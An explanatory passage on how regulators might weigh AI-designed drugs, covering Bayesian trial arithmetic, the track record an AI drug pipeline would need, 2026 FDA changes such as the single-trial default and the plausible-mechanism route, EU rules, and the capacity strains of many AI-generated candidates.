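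People can also disagree about the weights. Montazerhodjat and Lo say that patients' views could help set them. BioSpace's *FDA's new rare disease framework aims to leverage patient voices* quotes an anonymous commenter who asked the FDA to give patients and families "a formal voice on acceptable risk". Karim Mikhail, who runs the FDA's center for biologics, told BioSpace that the agency now hears from patients "way too late", after companies have designed their trials.

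### How far to trust a drug designed by AI

If AI produced better candidates, the same trial result would be more convincing. Let p be the share of candidates that work. With 90% power and a 2.5% false-positive rate,

chance that a drug works after a positive trial = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.025(1 − p))

| Candidates that work | After one positive trial | After two positive trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 99.3% |
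| 30% | 94% | 99.8% |
| 60% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

One positive trial of a drug from the best source is thus nearly as convincing as two for a drug from the worst. The best source could also justify a smaller trial. If 60% of its candidates worked, a drug that passed a trial with a 34% false-positive rate would still have an 80% chance of working. Such a trial would need only about 28% as many events as the usual standard requires, according to the formula for event-driven trials.

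Drugs entering Phase 3 today may already be about this good, since 58% of them go on to an application for approval. But those drugs have passed two phases of human testing. An AI would have to design drugs that are as good straight from the laboratory before regulators could relax the standard for the first trials in patients.

The AI would also have to show how reliably its drugs succeed. If their true success rate were 90%, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 29. Regulators would therefore need 29 straight successes to be 95% confident that the true rate was above 90%. If one drug failed, they would need 45 successes out of 46. Even an AI whose drugs succeeded 95% of the time would have only a 23% chance of getting through the first 29 without a failure.

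Companies could run those 29 trials at the same time, so building the record might take only as long as one trial, though for heart disease that could still be several years. By then developers might have replaced the AI with a newer version, and regulators would have to decide whether the old record applied to it. Success with cholesterol drugs would also be weak evidence of success with dementia drugs. A good record on benefits does not remove the need to look for rare harms, because the rule of three applies however a drug was designed.

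### Approve sooner, keep strict proof, or make proof cheaper

Tabarrok would rather approve drugs earlier and learn from their use. He notes that once the FDA has approved a drug for one disease, doctors can prescribe it for others without the agency's approval, and that medicine already relies heavily on such prescriptions. Supporters of "right to try" laws argue on moral grounds that a dying person should decide which risks to take. A 2018 federal law lets people with life-threatening illnesses bypass the FDA to seek drugs that have completed Phase 1, if these patients have no approved option left and cannot join a trial. Few patients have used it. Companies can refuse to supply the drug, and the FDA already grants nearly all requests under an older program.

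Monitoring after approval works well for an unusual harm, such as a rare vaccine reaction, but badly when a drug causes more of something that is already common. Until the CAST trial, for example, doctors did not notice that two heart-rhythm drugs were killing some of their patients.

Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard physician and lawyer, resigned as an FDA adviser in 2021 over the approval of aducanumab. He accepts early approval in principle, but wants it to be based on well-supported surrogates and followed by prompt confirmatory trials. Critics like him note that many cancer drugs given accelerated approval still haven't been proven to help patients live longer or better. They worry that once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to finish a trial and patients have less reason to join one. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter from the consumer group Public Citizen, calls for rigorous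 standards that apply consistently to all new products.

Teslo wants to make trials faster and cheaper, not optional. She argues that they would be more than a formality even if AI designed excellent drugs, because they teach researchers how the body responds as well as confirming that a drug works. In her view, an AI could not become nearly certain about new drugs without much more data from people. She also expects investors to keep favoring diseases where treatments can show results quickly, because trials are slow.

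Her proposal avoids much of the conflict between the other two, because patients would wait less for equally strong evidence. But it helps most when outcomes are known quickly. A cheaper, better-organized trial of streptokinase could have given an answer within months, whereas a trial of Alzheimer's prevention would still take years. For slow diseases, society would still have to choose between waiting and acting on weaker evidence.

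### What American and European regulators require

In February 2026 the FDA's leaders announced that they would normally ask for one main trial instead of two. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) acknowledge that a second trial cuts the chance of a false positive for an inert substance from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. They argue that companies can now support a single trial with other evidence, such as proof that the drug hits its target. The FDA could still demand a second trial if, for example, the drug's mechanism were vague or the first trial measured a surrogate outcome.

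Aducanumab shows the risk of relying on a single trial. Biogen ran two, and only one had a favorable result. If it had run just one, it might have got that result. Evidence about the drug's target, amyloid, would not necessarily have corrected the mistake, because the drug removed amyloid in both trials.

The new default is also less settled than the announcement suggested. Both men left the agency within three months. The FDA's June guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), is a draft labeled "Not for implementation". The draft treats one trial plus supporting evidence as a routine route to approval but does not explicitly make it the default, according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* (2026). In July, acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas said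 that two other journal articles by Prasad and Makary were not FDA policy, as BioSpace's *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad's papers as lawmaker blasts 'shoot-from-the-hip' policymaking* reports. Diamantas has since resigned, effective 4 December, and Sara Brenner will replace him, according to Bascom and Cooper's *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (2026).

Congress has explicitly allowed approval on one trial since 1997. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 approvals already rested most often on a single study. The FDA's one-trial policy would therefore matter most for common conditions such as diabetes and high cholesterol, where even one large trial may miss some benefits and risks, according to an expert quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. Prasad and Makary put the cost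 of a main trial at $30 million to $150 million. Dropping one trial saves that money but saves little time if the company would have run both at once, as Biogen did.

The FDA's priority vouchers speed up its review but leave the trials unchanged. A faster review loses less knowledge than a shorter trial would, though it gives reviewers less time to find errors. The agency's criteria for granting the vouchers include lowering a drug's price and manufacturing it in the United States, neither of which makes the evidence easier to judge.

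A third change, the "plausible mechanism" route, is for treatments that fit too few people for a randomized trial. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, whose disease let toxic ammonia build up in his blood. They used a gene editor that researchers had designed for his mutation in about six months. Makary introduced the route that November, and the FDA issued draft guidance on 23 February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026). A further draft in November covers applications to sell personalized gene editors and how companies should manage them after approval, according to Legal 500's *FDA Signals A "Fit-for-Purpose" Era For Rare Disease Developers* (2026).

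Developers using this route would show that the treatment corrects the known cause of the disease and that patients do better than the disease's natural history predicts. This fits the logic of Bayesian decision analysis, since many of these diseases are severe and have no other treatment. BioSpace's *FDA's latest rare disease framework seeks to prioritize consistency in flexibility* reports that only 5% of rare diseases have an approved treatment. But even if ten patients in a row did well, each with a different edit, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in four. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) advises companies to plan early how they will collect safety data, because little may exist at approval.

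European rules are similar in outline but place more conditions on a single trial.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Main trials | One or two | No fixed number, but a single trial must be especially convincing |
| Approval before full proof | Accelerated approval | Conditional authorization, which companies must renew every year |
| Too few patients for full proof | Plausible mechanism (draft) | Authorization under exceptional circumstances, with yearly reassessment |
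| Review | 8–12 months, or 1–2 with a voucher | Up to 210 days, or 150 for urgent drugs, plus time for the company to answer questions |

After approval, many European countries compare a new drug with existing treatments before deciding what to pay for it. A company that wins approval with limited evidence may therefore have to produce more evidence before many patients can get the drug.

### If thousands of candidates arrive at once

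Bayesian decision analysis evaluates one drug at a time and assumes that patients go without if regulators reject it, which is roughly true of pancreatic cancer today. If AI supplied dozens of promising drugs for the disease, rejecting one good drug would harm patients less, because another might soon take its place. Looser standards would also let through more useless drugs. Of 1,000 candidates that don't work, 25 would pass at the usual false-positive rate and 279 at the rate the paper recommends for pancreatic cancer. Doctors would then struggle to tell which of the approved drugs to prescribe. Regulators would therefore have reason to tighten standards if AI supplied many candidates, though a higher success rate would be a reason to loosen them.

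Volunteers could run out first. If 5,000 people have a rare disease and AI designs 20 drugs for it, testing each drug in a separate trial, with 250 people taking the drug and 250 in a control group, would require 10,000 volunteers. A platform trial, in which all 20 drugs share one control group of 250, would require 5,250, still more than everyone with the disease. Researchers would have to test the drugs in turn or choose among them, so reliably predicting which ones would fail would be especially valuable.

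The FDA would need roughly 20 times as many reviewers to approve 1,000 new drugs a year, instead of about 50, with today's methods. AI could check data and draft questions, but Tobolowsky and Valentine argue that the time experts spend interpreting results is "time well spent", and that these experts' meetings with companies often speed up development. A regulator that relied on the same AI that had designed a drug might miss any mistakes the AI had missed.

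A visible failure could make people distrust treatments that work. The Philippines gave the dengue vaccine Dengvaxia to more than 800,000 children before its maker, Sanofi, announced in November 2017 that the vaccine could make a later infection worse in people who had never had dengue before vaccination. Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo (2018) found that the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe fell from 82% in 2015 to 21% in 2018. One bad approval can therefore also harm children whose parents refuse a measles vaccine, and the cost model for a single drug leaves those children out.
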